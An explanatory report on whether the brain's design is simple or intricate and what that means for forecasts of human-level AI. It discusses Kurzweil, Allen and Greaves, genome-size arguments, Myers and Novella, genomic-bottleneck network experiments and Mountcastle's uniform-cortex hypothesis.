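# Is the brain a large simple network or complex machinery? How the answer bears on forecasts of human-level AI

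## Two pictures of the brain and the dates they suggest

Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Forecasts of its arrival often start from the human brain, the only system known to do all of that work, but forecasters disagree about how the brain produces intelligence. On the simple-network view, human intelligence comes mainly from a few general learning principles applied at large scale. People who hold this view tend to expect human-level AI soon after computers become powerful enough. On the complex-machinery view, intelligence depends on many specialised mechanisms that evolution shaped separately. People who hold this view tend to expect human-level AI only after a long series of discoveries. There are exceptions, since some forecasters think the brain is very complex but still expect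 human-level AI early, and others think the brain is fairly simple but doubt that today's AI works in the right way.

### Allen and Greaves against Kurzweil

Clear statements of both views appeared within about a week in October 2011. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, had for years predicted a "singularity", a period in which machines more intelligent than people change the world too fast for anyone to predict what follows. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected machines to match "the range and subtlety of human intelligence" within a quarter of a century and the singularity to follow in 2045.

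Kurzweil derived these dates from trends in hardware. According to Fourmilab's review of the book, he reasoned that computing power at a given price doubles every year, so the capacity of a human brain would cost about $1,000 by around 2020. Engineers would then work out and emulate the brain's structure, and by around 2030 they would have a machine that passes the Turing test, meaning that a judge who converses with it cannot tell it from a person. That is a narrower test than doing nearly all intellectual work. Kurzweil kept to this date in a later survey of experts, IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*, where he answered that computers would match people by 2029 wherever people were still ahead.

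Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed this timetable in *MIT Technology Review*. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), they argued that the singularity would be "a very long time coming" and certainly would not come by 2045. Fast hardware needs software, and they said nobody could write that software without a deep scientific understanding of human cognition. They saw no sign that this understanding was accelerating as computer chips were. Allen was still hopeful about computing, and *Paul Allen says that the Singularity is far, far away* (2011) reprints a remark that sophisticated computers would bring "an incredible unleashing of human creativity".

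Allen and Greaves went further and argued that it would slow down because of a "complexity brake". As scientists look more closely at a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it, and their theories grow more complicated. This argument rests on a strong claim about brain structure. In a passage reproduced in Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, Allen and Greaves wrote that evolution had shaped every structure in the brain precisely to do a particular thing, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors (tiny electronic switches) in regular arrays. In their account, better instruments made the brain harder to describe, since each closer look revealed more variation.

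A wiring diagram of the brain would not solve the problem either. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* highlights their comparison with birds, in which a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight because one must also know how the parts work together.

Kurzweil replied on 19 October in *Kurzweil responds* (2011). He spent most of the opening complaining that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book and had cited only an essay from 2001. Kurzweil's 2012 book, *How to Create a Mind*, gave a fuller answer, which the science writer Matt Ridley summarised in a newspaper column and found persuasive. In the book, Kurzweil argued that the genome is far too small to describe a separate design for every circuit, and that the brain is highly repetitive, with one basic kind of pattern-recognising circuit occurring perhaps 300 million times. Brain scans by Van Wedeen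 of Harvard Medical School and colleagues had also found that many of the brain's fibres run in a regular grid. Kurzweil therefore saw the brain as one part, copied many times and then filled in by experience, rather than the millions of custom-made parts that Allen and Greaves saw.

### Neurons, networks and arithmetic

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons and sends out a brief electrical pulse when enough signals arrive together. The human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons. They affect one another at junctions called synapses, of which there are 100 trillion or more. Experience changes how strongly each synapse passes on a signal, and most neuroscientists think these changes are the main way the brain stores what it learns. The cortex is the brain's folded outer sheet, a few millimetres thick, and it handles much of perception, language and planning.

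An artificial neural network is a computer program that loosely imitates this arrangement. Each unit takes in numbers x₁, x₂, … xₙ from other units, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through some simple function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Each weight represents the strength of a synapse. At the start the weights are random and the network's output is useless. Training means giving the network an example, measuring how wrong its output is, changing every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeating this a huge number of times. The standard way to find the direction for each weight is backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output through every layer of units.

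A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or an addition, and FLOP/s is the number a computer performs per second. Sending a signal through one weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so a network of a billion weights performs about two billion FLOP for each piece of input. When Kurzweil wrote of a computer with the capacity of a brain, he was comparing the machine's operations per second with an estimate of how many the brain's neurons and synapses perform.

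### From a claim about the brain to a date

Although they reached opposite conclusions, Kurzweil and his critics reasoned in much the same way. The argument that they shared goes roughly like this:

1. Human-level AI needs enough computation and a good enough design.
2. The brain shows that at least one design works.
3. The simpler that design is, the sooner researchers will find it or something equivalent.
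4. So if the design is simple, hardware sets the date, and if the design is intricate, discovery does.

Human-level AI has to wait for both the hardware and the design, so its date is T = max(T_hardware, T_design). Forecasts of an early arrival tend to include a year and forecasts of a late one tend not to, because hardware is easier to date than design. If an estimate of the brain's computation is too low by a factor of a thousand, the hardware date moves by only ten years, assuming one doubling a year. Discoveries follow no comparable trend. This was the main criticism in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts. It breaks Allen's essay into numbered premises and finds that the controversial ones, about the rate of progress in brain science and in AI, have too little support to evaluate. Slow progress and a long way to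 go do not by themselves imply that the goal is out of reach by any particular year.

The formula also treats the two dates as independent, but they probably are not, because researchers with faster computers can try out more designs.

Hardly anyone disputes that human-level AI needs both computation and design. How much computation it needs is still unknown and depends largely on how much a single neuron does. If a neuron is about as simple as an artificial unit, computers are probably already powerful enough, but they may not be if each neuron is itself a small computer.

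The brain is also indisputably a working example of human-level intelligence, but it works after years of experience in a body, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce it. The size of the genome limits how much design a brain can start with, and the evolutionary record gives some hint of how hard that design was to find.

The case for early human-level AI depends mostly on the step from "simple" to "soon," which is also by far its weakest. One problem is that a short design can be very hard to find. A design for a learning system made of neuron-like units that takes 300 bits to write down, fewer than forty characters of text, is one of 2³⁰⁰ candidates of that length, or about 10⁹⁰. Nobody could find it by trying them all. Evolution and researchers make progress only because some designs partly work and lead to better ones. A design's length therefore matters less than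 whether a series of partial successes leads to it. Engineers arrived at the airliner, which has millions of parts, in a few decades because each improvement was useful in itself.

The words "or something equivalent" raise another problem. According to AI Impacts' summary of the essay, Allen and Greaves recognised three ways to get the software, all of which they thought unlikely by 2045: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. Within days, Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, objected that scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand, so the argument from lack of understanding fails. Allen and Greaves had already partly answered this, since a scan shows where the parts are, but a simulation must also get right what each part does. That still requires much less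 than a theory of cognition, so Cannon's objection weakens their argument somewhat, though it doesn't show that scanning would be quick.

Their view of building AI from scratch has held up worst. They thought that AI research was far from producing anything equivalent to a brain and that the complexity brake would slow it too. Large networks built from scratch have since taken over much of AI, while neuroscience is still far from a detailed understanding of the brain. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who wants the two fields to work together more closely, told Middlebrooks (2024) that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, bear "very little resemblance" to anything Zador expects to find in the brain. AI evidently did not have to wait for brain science. But if Zador is right, the success of transformers is poor evidence that the brain is simple, since researchers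 may have found algorithms quite different from the brain's.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, an essay against appeals to the brain's complexity, also uses the comparison with birds, but draws the opposite conclusion. It lists the ways brains differ from artificial networks beside the ways birds differ from flying machines. Birds flap, for example, whereas aeroplanes have propellers and fixed wings. Aeroplanes fly despite these differences. Allen and Greaves, however, were writing about simulating "an actual bird", which is much harder than flying. How well the analogy holds therefore depends on how much the machine is meant to do. An aeroplane cannot land on a twig or feed itself, and a machine able to do nearly *all* of what people do with their minds would have to match more of the brain's abilities than an aeroplane matches of a bird's. Still, the essay establishes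 that an intricate natural design need not be the only design.

Whether a simple brain would mean that human-level AI is coming soon depends partly on neuroscience, specifically on whether the cortex runs one learning algorithm throughout and how much inborn machinery the brain has outside it. The rest depends on what large artificial networks can already do and how many basic ideas they still lack.

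### Five things that can be simple or complex

Much of the disagreement is about what "simple" means, which this report has not yet defined. A brain or an AI system can be simple or complex in at least five respects, and it can be simple in one and very complex in another.

| What can be simple or complex | In a brain | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rule: the procedure by which a network changes its connections in response to experience | How synapses strengthen and weaken | Backpropagation, applied to every weight alike |
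| Architecture: the plan of a network before it learns, its parts and how they connect | Regions, cell types and the wiring that genes lay down | A layer of standard form, repeated dozens of times |
| Training signal: the measure of error or reward that tells a network what to learn | Errors of prediction, and also pain, hunger or the approval of others | How badly the model predicted the next piece of text, and later on, scores for its answers |
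| Learned content: the knowledge and skills stored in the connections after learning | A language, a trade, several thousand faces | Facts and skills stored in the weights |
| Computation: what the trained network does with an input | What circuits do in the moment of recognising a face | The steps that lead from a given text to a prediction |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. A telephone directory with ten million entries holds a lot of content, but the procedure for using it is trivial. A basic chess program runs a long, branching search at every move, though it contains little more than the rules of the game and a way to score a position. Trained networks can resemble either the directory or the chess program.

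Language models, which are networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text, show how far apart the rows can be. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a public program for training such models, describes the architecture in about 300 lines of code and runs the training in about 300 more. Together these take up some 30 kilobytes, though the program also relies on a large library of general mathematical routines. nanoGPT follows the design of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights, which at two bytes each fill 3 gigabytes, about a hundred thousand times as much space as the code that can produce them. GPT-3, released a year later, had more than a hundred times as many weights, 175 billion, with nearly the same design. Everything that the weights contain beyond the code came from the training text and from chance. The makers of today's models add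 many further signals after the first stage of training, such as checks on whether a program runs or a proof is valid, so a system with a very short learning rule can end up with a long and detailed list of things that it is rewarded for.

A system's design information is the number of bits needed to specify it before it learns anything. It covers the learning rule, the architecture and the training signals. It excludes what the system learns and the computation it ends up running, because training supplies both. This matters for forecasts because researchers have to discover the design information, or something that does the same job, but not the rest.

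Variation among adult brain circuits is weak evidence of a complicated design, because learning also produces it. In 2011, Allen and Greaves wrote that evolution *and environmental factors* had refined every individual circuit in the brain, but the environment shapes circuits mostly through learning. Two brains that began with identical plans would differ at every synapse after twenty years of different experience, and a scientist who looked closer and closer would keep finding more variation. So would someone who examined GPT-2 weight by weight without having seen the code. A system that runs on simple principles can contain unlimited detail. A reader who commented on Kling's post made the related point that the world looked hopelessly complex before Newton simplified it.

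Their other claim, that evolution shaped each structure for a particular job, does concern the brain's design. If it is true of every small circuit, the complex-machinery view is right. Kurzweil's point about the genome is directly relevant to whether it is.

Kurzweil's evidence of repetition is less decisive than it looks. If the cortex does contain 300 million copies of one kind of circuit, its architecture is simple, but that doesn't settle what those circuits compute once they have learned, or how many training signals the rest of the brain sends them. The comparison with computers that Allen and Greaves chose works against the point they used it to make. Billions of identical transistors can run software of any complexity, so regular hardware is little evidence of how complicated the program is. Similarly, a grid of fibres laid out like Manhattan's streets is little evidence of what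 the brain computes.

### How many algorithms would still be few?

Most of these distinctions appear in *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky* (Marblestone and Karnofsky, 2016). Karnofsky worked at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that was about to make risks from advanced AI a priority. Marblestone, a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised the project. They discussed whether the brain might use "a relatively small number of basic algorithmic approaches" for most important cognitive tasks. Karnofsky wanted to say in a blog post that this was possible, and asked for a credible source that treated it as an open question.

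Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote about "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This is a different test from whether AI can do all the intellectual work that people do. A companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, says the number of missing ideas might matter because, if it is small, AI could improve quickly and unexpectedly, leaving society little time to prepare.

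Marblestone agreed that the question was open and called the idea "definitely not a crazy" one. But the reply began by taking the question apart. A learning rule is one thing and a computation is another. An artificial network usually has backpropagation everywhere, and inside the network this one rule gives rise to a huge number of different computations. So when people say that the cortex is the same all over, they could mean any of three things, which Marblestone listed in rising order of plausibility:

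- a common computation, with every area of the cortex processing its data in the same way in real time;
- a common learning rule, with data and training signals shaping the circuits in similar ways everywhere, whatever those circuits end up computing;
- a common communication interface, with every area exchanging signals in a standard format while the circuits, learning rules and computations behind it may be quite specialised.

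This order is roughly what one would expect, because each claim on the list is weaker than the one above it. Each also gives less support to a forecast that human-level AI will come early. If every area of the cortex runs the same computation, then whoever works it out for one area has worked it out for all of them. A common learning rule would help nearly as much, because training can produce the different computations without anyone having to understand them. But a common interface is compatible with a hundred specialised devices, each of which researchers would still have to discover. The version that Marblestone found most plausible therefore supports an early forecast least.

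Even if the cortex were perfectly uniform, the rest of the brain would still need explaining. Marblestone mentioned the basal ganglia, which seem to be heavily involved in decisions and in learning from reward; the thalamus, which seems to route information over long distances; and the hippocampus, which serves memory and navigation. Jeff Hawkins, an entrepreneur turned brain theorist and the best-known advocate of a uniform cortex, treats the hippocampus as just the top layer of the cortex's hierarchy, but there was no consensus on that.

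Marblestone did not claim to know how many algorithms there are, but would still call 20 or 30 "small", because neuroscientists could realistically hope to understand all of them and how they interact, and AI researchers could then use what they learned. This is a sensible standard for a research programme but a very loose guide to dates. If 25 discoveries had to be made one after another, at one every two years, they would take fifty years. The wait would be far shorter if several groups could work on them in parallel, or if AI needed only five of them. Understanding the interactions could also be more work than understanding the mechanisms themselves, since 25 mechanisms make 300 pairs. Someone who accepts Marblestone's number could therefore side either with Kurzweil or with Allen and Greaves.

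Marblestone's work at the time drew on both pictures. With the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Tom Dean, Marblestone had recently written an essay questioning the uniformity of the cortex, and cited the need for such an essay as proof that many people took the uniform picture seriously. Marblestone was also working with other colleagues on a paper which proposed that the brain has at least one very powerful general learning mechanism, a biological counterpart of backpropagation, and that it generates a wide variety of "cost functions" to train its networks. A cost function is a formula that provides a training signal by assigning a number to how badly the network is doing. On this proposal, the learning rule is simple, and the detail that evolution produced is in the many specific training signals.

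Marblestone noted in the emails that in 2016 there were "exactly zero" detailed wiring maps comparing different areas of the cortex, so people could check very little. He added that ambitious theories like Hawkins's were perhaps likely to be wrong at some level. Nearly ten years later, the emphasis on training signals was stronger. The summary of Dwarkesh's interview, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, describes the brain's "secret sauce" as its reward functions, not its architecture. If that is right, whether the brain is simple has no single answer, and the part that is hard to copy may be one that neither Kurzweil nor Allen and Greaves discussed much.

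### Minsky's society

Marblestone suggested *The Society of Mind*, by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, as the opposite extreme from a single uniform learning rule. Minsky published the book in 1986, having developed the theory since the early 1970s. Its 270 short essays describe a mind built from "agents", small processes that have no intelligence of their own. For example, a child who stacks blocks has an agent called Builder, which only switches on other agents that begin the tower, add to it and determine when to stop. The agent that adds a block relies on others to find a block, get hold of it and put it in place. Minsky thought that the whole mind was organised this way, with many small skills making up what looks from outside like one.

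The book can naturally be read as applying the complex-machinery view to software. Minsky had already criticized simple networks in *Perceptrons*, an earlier book with Seymour Papert, which helped stall neural-network research for years by convincing people that the networks of the day were too simple to do much. As Marblestone points out, researchers have since found that simple learning rules can produce extremely complex computation, given the right architecture and data. That weakens the case against networks but not Minsky's picture of the finished mind, because a trained network might well contain something like a society of agents that nobody designed.

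Marblestone also doubted that the contrast was as sharp as it looks. *The Society of Mind* has many agents but arguably only a few principles for making and connecting them. One is Minsky's theory of memory, in which a "K-line" reactivates the agents that were active when the mind last solved a similar problem. The book would then be consistent with a brain that has a few principles of growth and learning, which build on one another in a complicated order that the genes control quite precisely.

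A mind made of many parts does not have to mean a late date either. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* describes how cognitive science led its author to a picture close to Minsky's. In this picture, the brain's algorithms could look as "dumb" up close as those in narrow AI, meaning programs that do a single task. This made human-level AI seem *more* achievable to the author. If the parts are that ordinary, people might build them one at a time and then combine them. Combining them could turn out to be most of the work, though, and the essay says that animal brains combine their parts in "dazzlingly complex and robust ways".

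The date Minsky's picture suggests depends a good deal on where the agents come from. If a child's brain builds most of them through learning, an artificial network might build its own, and their number would hardly matter to a forecaster. If evolution had to design each one separately, the instructions for all of them must fit in the genome.

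## How much brain design the genome can hold

The genome is the DNA sequence that a person inherits. It is about 3.1 billion base pairs long, and each position holds one of four chemical letters. Kurzweil's case for a simple brain leans heavily on how short that is. The reasoning takes three steps:

1. Whatever design a brain has before it learns anything, a child gets through the genome.
2. The genome holds little information.
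3. So the design is small, however complicated an adult brain looks.

The second step is arithmetic. Picking one letter out of four takes 2 bits, so the genome can hold at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. A list of the brain's wiring would be far longer. For every synapse it would have to give the neuron on the other side, and picking one neuron out of about 100 billion takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits. With 200 trillion synapses, that comes to

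2×10¹⁴ × 37 ≈ 7.4×10¹⁵ bits,

or about 925 terabytes, which is 1.2 million times what the genome can hold. And the list still leaves out how strong each synapse is.

The number of synapses is known only roughly, but that hardly matters here. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, assumes half as many and calculates that specifying their connections would take 3.7×10¹⁵ bits. In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*, Zador's colleague Alexei Koulakov estimates 280 terabytes for the cortex alone, about 400,000 times the genome's capacity. Even at one bit per synapse, which *Lost in translation* treats as implausibly low, the brain would need about 16,000 times more than the genome can hold. By contrast, the roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, so a complete table of which ones connect takes about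 91,000 bits, and its genome has room for 200 million. Zador points out that a worm's genome could therefore list every connection, while a mammal's has to contain rules for wiring.

The genome is too small to specify each brain circuit separately, so Allen and Greaves's claim that evolution refined every individual circuit cannot be literally true.

*Lost in translation* also concludes from the gap that much of the brain's functional architecture must differ from person to person. That may well be true, but the gap alone doesn't prove it. Zador's simplest example of a rule, "connect to your four nearest neighbours", would produce the same grid in every brain, at any size. A small genome shows that the wiring is either regular or partly left to chance and experience, and in real brains it seems to be both.

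### Kurzweil's 25 megabytes

Kurzweil puts the useful content of the genome far below 775 megabytes, but his estimates have varied. *THE ASCENDANCE OF SCIENCE AND TECHNOLOGY* (2002) gives 12 million bytes, and *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on Edge, gives 23 million. By 2005 his estimate was 30 to 100 million.

He got there in two ways. The first was to compress the whole genome, which is full of repeats, such as a sequence called Alu that occurs hundreds of thousands of times. Kurzweil thought standard methods could shrink it by 90 percent, to about 80 million bytes. The second was to count genes. He took 26,000 genes of 3,000 letters each, which makes 78 million letters, or about 20 million bytes. Genes use 64 three-letter "words" for only 21 meanings, and removing this redundancy cuts the total to 15 million bytes. Ordinary compression takes it below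 12 million. Kurzweil then assumed that the DNA that switches genes on and off holds about as much again, for a total of around 24 million. His earlier figures of 12 and 23 million look like this count without and with that DNA.

Compression shrinks the human genome far less than Kurzweil estimated. Programs designed for DNA get it down to about 1.6 bits per letter, a saving of a fifth. The old copies of Alu have each picked up their own mutations, and a lossless method has to record every one, though most of them do nothing. Comparisons between mammals suggest that natural selection has preserved only about a tenth of the genome, which would be roughly 80 megabytes. Kurzweil's range is therefore reasonable, but compression is the wrong argument for it. Raw genome length is a poor guide in any case, since the marbled lungfish, as Zador mentions, has a genome more than 40 times as long as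 ours.

At the Singularity Summit in August 2010, Kurzweil took 50 million bytes as the compressed size of the genome, assigned half of it to the brain, and converted those 25 million bytes into "a million lines of code". That count is too low because it allows 25 bytes per line, which is about right for uncompressed code, but the 25 million bytes are compressed. Source code usually compresses to a quarter or a fifth of its size, so a fairer equivalent would be four or five million lines.

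That is roughly 7,000 to 8,000 times as long as nanoGPT, which defines and trains a language model in about 600 lines. Kurzweil (2007) estimated that the design of the cerebellum, the region at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, takes a few tens of thousands of bytes. It has four types of neuron in one module, which repeats ten billion times with some random variation. If other regions need about as much, 25 megabytes has room for several hundred more, all different. In the 2002 piece, Kurzweil had already written that the brain "is not one big neural net" and described it as hundreds of regions with different principles of operation. The genome is too small to specify trillions of custom-made parts, but it could easily specify a thousand.

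### The quarrel with Myers and Novella

The biologist PZ Myers attacked the million-lines estimate in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, within days of the talk. Part of the dispute that followed was over a press misreport that Kurzweil expected the brain to be reverse-engineered within a decade. Myers also thought Kurzweil planned to do this from the genome. Kurzweil replied that he had said two decades, and that the genome was only evidence of how big the job was. Myers (2010) answered in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* that the date had never been the issue.

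Myers questioned whether the brain's design is in the genome at all. According to him, the genome contains molecular tools and some logic for when to use them, and the brain takes shape as billions of cells act on one another. One example is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that helps control how cells multiply. At Kurzweil's rate of compression it would come to about 12 bytes, yet its effects depend on several other proteins, and biologists could discover those effects only by experiment. Myers concluded that the size of a "seed of information" can't be treated as an upper bound on the complexity of what grows from it.

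It helps to write the bound out. Suppose development is a procedure D that takes a genome g, input from the surroundings e, and a long run of chance events r, and turns them into a brain. Anyone who had all four could rebuild that brain exactly, so the shortest full description of it is no longer than

|g| + |D| + |e| + |r|

give or take a small constant, where the bars mean length in bits. Myers is right that |g| alone is not the limit. For a forecaster, though, what matters is whether the other three terms contain any design that AI researchers would have to discover.

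Chance probably adds more bits to the brain than any other source, but it contributes the least to the design. Myers says that every pyramidal neuron, the most common type of cell in the cortex, is "as unique as a snowflake", and that a cortex made of identical copies would not work. But he also says that the genome doesn't specify these differences, and identical twins both end up with working brains even though their neurons differ in many small ways. A designer needs variation of roughly the right kind, which a program can provide with one line that draws random numbers, as is already done to set the starting state of artificial networks.

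The neurologist Steven Novella raised a more serious objection, about the brain's surroundings, in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). He objected that Kurzweil kept referring to the brain before it interacts with its environment, when there is no such thing. The visual cortex needs visual input to organise itself, binocular vision needs both eyes, and the language areas need to hear language. Novella is right about development, and an artificial brain grown the same way would need something like these experiences. But the experiences are very ordinary. A child's visual cortex will develop in a city or a forest, so the scenery can't be supplying detailed instructions for building it. It supplies what this report has called learned content, which researchers don't need to invent.

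That leaves D, the machinery of the cell. DNA can't build anything without an egg, which comes from the mother and contains enzymes and the molecular machines that make proteins. The usual reply is that the mother's genome specified that machinery too, so most of it is already counted. Kurzweil allowed for it and thought it left the order of magnitude unchanged. This seems correct for inherited information, since DNA carries nearly all of it.

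The reply is less convincing about physics. A gene gives only the sequence of a protein. Physical forces then fold the protein into shape and determine what it sticks to, so the genome doesn't have to encode those steps, but a programmer would. Twelve bytes may be enough for a cell to make RHEB, but they are nowhere near enough to program what RHEB does. A design that takes 25 megabytes in the genome could therefore take far more in a programming language, and Myers is right that 25 megabytes of genome doesn't imply a million lines of code. This matters a great deal for simulating how a brain grows, but much less for building a learning system as good as the one that results, because a large share of what genes do in the brain, such as feeding cells and moving them into position, has no counterpart in a computer.

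Myers's comparison with computer chips is weaker. Myers wrote that counting the transistors in an Intel processor doesn't show that operating systems and games are small, and that a perfect emulator of the chip doesn't come with *Halo: Reach*. That is true, but programmers wrote the game and somebody loaded it from outside. A brain could get its software from outside only through experience. If the genome provides fairly simple hardware and experience provides the software, the simple-network view is correct.

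In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) propose that the genome encodes a "generative model" of the organism, a description both sides could probably accept. They compare it to a type of artificial network that compresses its data into a short list of numbers and then regenerates something like the original from that list. In an organism, evolution does the compressing and development does the regenerating. This is consistent with Kurzweil's view that the genome is compact and with Myers's view that it is not a blueprint. The genome would also be very hard to read, because most traits depend on many scattered genes at once. Its size therefore limits how much design there is but doesn't help anyone see what the design is, and by the end of their quarrel neither man was claiming otherwise.

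Another of Novella's objections is harder to dismiss. The brain's modules repeat, but each copy has its own meaningful pattern of connections to other regions and to the body. A description of one module followed by "repeat a billion times" leaves those patterns out. Kurzweil had said that the connections were also highly redundant, but Novella saw no reason to assume this.

### Squeezing a network through a small genome

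Kurzweil concluded from the mismatch between genome and wiring that the brain starts out fairly simple and fills up with experience. Zador, who calls this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck", thinks that most of what animals do is innate. Spiders can hunt from birth, and colts can walk within hours. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dig. Animals don't have time to learn skills like these, so the short rules in the genome must build circuits that can already perform specific tasks.

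It isn't obvious that short rules can build a working brain. Kurzweil often compared the genome with the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed picture generated by a formula about six characters long. But nobody chose that picture in advance. Evolution had to find rules that build a spider able to spin a web, which is much harder than finding rules that produce any intricate result.

Zador and three colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). They used a large network that performs a task and a much smaller one that acts as its genome. The small network takes the labels of two neurons in the large one (ten binary digits each, in the simplest case) and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair generates all the large network's weights. To find a good genome,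 they trained the large network briefly on its task, trained the small one to imitate the resulting weights, and put the imitations back into the large network. They repeated this cycle 500 times for handwritten digits, then measured how well a newly generated network performed before any further learning.

| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Performance before further learning |
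|---|---|---|---|
| Reading handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% correct, against 98% after full training |
| The same | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% correct |
| Sorting colour photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10) | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% correct, against 89% after full training |
| Playing the video game BeamRider | 3.3 million | up to about 3,500-fold | Nearly as good as the trained network |
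| Making a simulated cheetah run (HalfCheetah) | not stated | 4.9-fold | Close to the trained level |

A random network scores 10 percent on either image task. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights of the digit network, its score also fell to 10 percent, so the genome had encoded an arrangement of weights and not just their typical sizes.

The 322-fold compression on the digit task is less impressive than it sounds, because the task needs far fewer than 636,010 weights. A plain linear classifier with 7,850 weights reads about 92 percent of the digits correctly, and a genome of 1,973 numbers is only about a fourfold reduction from that. Koulakov says that technology cannot yet match the 400,000-fold compression that the cortex implies. A real genome also has to provide for thousands of behaviours, while each of these artificial genomes provides for one.

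The compressed networks mostly gained a head start. On the photographs, they began at a higher level but learned at the same rate as a network that started from scratch. A genome trained on one task did not always help with another. One trained on digits slightly slowed learning on a similar set of clothing pictures. But a genome trained on the colour photographs helped a network learn to read house numbers as much as the full set of photograph weights did, with 92 times fewer parameters. Most of the benefit came from the early layers, which respond to simple visual features, while the last two layers hindered learning. The cheetah ran normally with its genome, whereas networks trained without one often learned to make it tumble or slide on its back. The cheetah with the genome also adapted faster when the researchers made gravity 50 percent stronger.

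*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing Novella's objection about repeated modules. The researchers built networks from identical copies of one module of 20 to 80 neurons. Each copy handled a slightly longer memory task than the one before, such as working out whether the last n digits of a stream contained an odd or even number of ones. Hamidi and others had found in 2024 that the connections between modules could not be copied too, so these had to vary from one link to the next, much as Novella said. But a small genome network could generate all of them. When the researchers trained the connections directly, every new module added thousands more parameters in the larger networks, while the genome network stayed almost the same size. The connections it generated were also similar from module to module.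 So copies can differ in ways that matter without taking much information to specify, at least in networks that do one simple kind of task.

Brain development is less exact than any of this. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a later version of the method that stores a probability distribution for each weight and draws the value from it at random, which is probably closer to what cells do.

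These experiments support Kurzweil's point about size, since short rules can build circuits that work from the start, but they don't support the idea that a small genome means a nearly blank brain. At four bytes per number, the genome for reading digits is about 8 kilobytes, and 25 megabytes would hold about 3,000 of that size. Reading digits is far simpler than spinning a web, but room for even a few hundred inborn skills is compatible with much of the complex-machinery view.

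### A small answer can take a long search

The genome argument limits the size of the brain's design, but not how long it would take to find. Twenty-five megabytes is 200 million bits, so a design of that size is one of 2²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, a number with about 60 million digits. The argument rules out every longer design but none of these.

Whether partial successes lead to a working design matters more than the number of candidate designs. The size of the genome does not indicate whether they do, or how much of the 25 megabytes a machine would need. Some of it controls breathing and digestion, and the small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees suggests that evolution added rather little of it after the two lineages split.

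The experiments with artificial genomes show that a short genome can still be hard to find. The shortest digit-reading genome had only 613 numbers, but to find it Shuvaev and colleagues used backpropagation to train a network a thousand times larger, and they fed what the network had learned back into the genome in every round. As they acknowledge, living things can't write what they learn into their DNA. Evolution had only blind variation and selection, and by Zador's account it succeeded only because it acted on quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. Attempts to imitate it in software have been disappointing. According to *Complex computation from developmental priors*, nobody has yet reproduced evolution's ability to produce new designs well enough to discover powerful architectures systematically.

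The hundreds of millions of years evolution took are no guide to how long researchers will need to find a missing algorithm, because researchers have advantages evolution lacked, including backpropagation and the ability to reason about why a design failed. But the fact that the design is short gives little reason to expect them to find it soon. Zador notes that a very short rule can specify a very capable network, such as "given the rules of Go, find the network that plays it as well as possible." People could have written that rule down in the 1950s, but it was about sixty years before anyone had a method and enough computing power to carry it out.

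## Whether the cortex runs one learning algorithm throughout

The genome is large enough to specify several hundred different designs for brain regions, but it may not do so. The cortex is the natural place to check, because its regions look much alike under a microscope.

### Mountcastle's hypothesis

The neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978 that every region of the cortex performs the same basic operation on whatever signals reach it. He inferred this from anatomists' finding that nearly all of the cortex has the same layers, main cell types and pattern of connections between them. On this hypothesis, the visual cortex is visual because its input comes from the eyes, and the motor cortex controls muscles because its output goes to them. Mountcastle attributed even the small differences in appearance between regions to their connections. Genes still matter, because they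 lay down the long connections that determine which region receives what.

Jeff Hawkins popularized the idea in *On Intelligence* (2004) and added a theory of what the algorithm is. In this theory, each region of the cortex learns patterns in its input and predicts what comes next. The regions form a hierarchy, so that one level handles letters and a higher one handles words or sentences. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argued instead that each small column of cortex learns models of whole objects. He still believed there was only one algorithm, but his account of it had changed considerably, so a person can be confident that the cortex runs a single algorithm and still be some way from knowing what it is.

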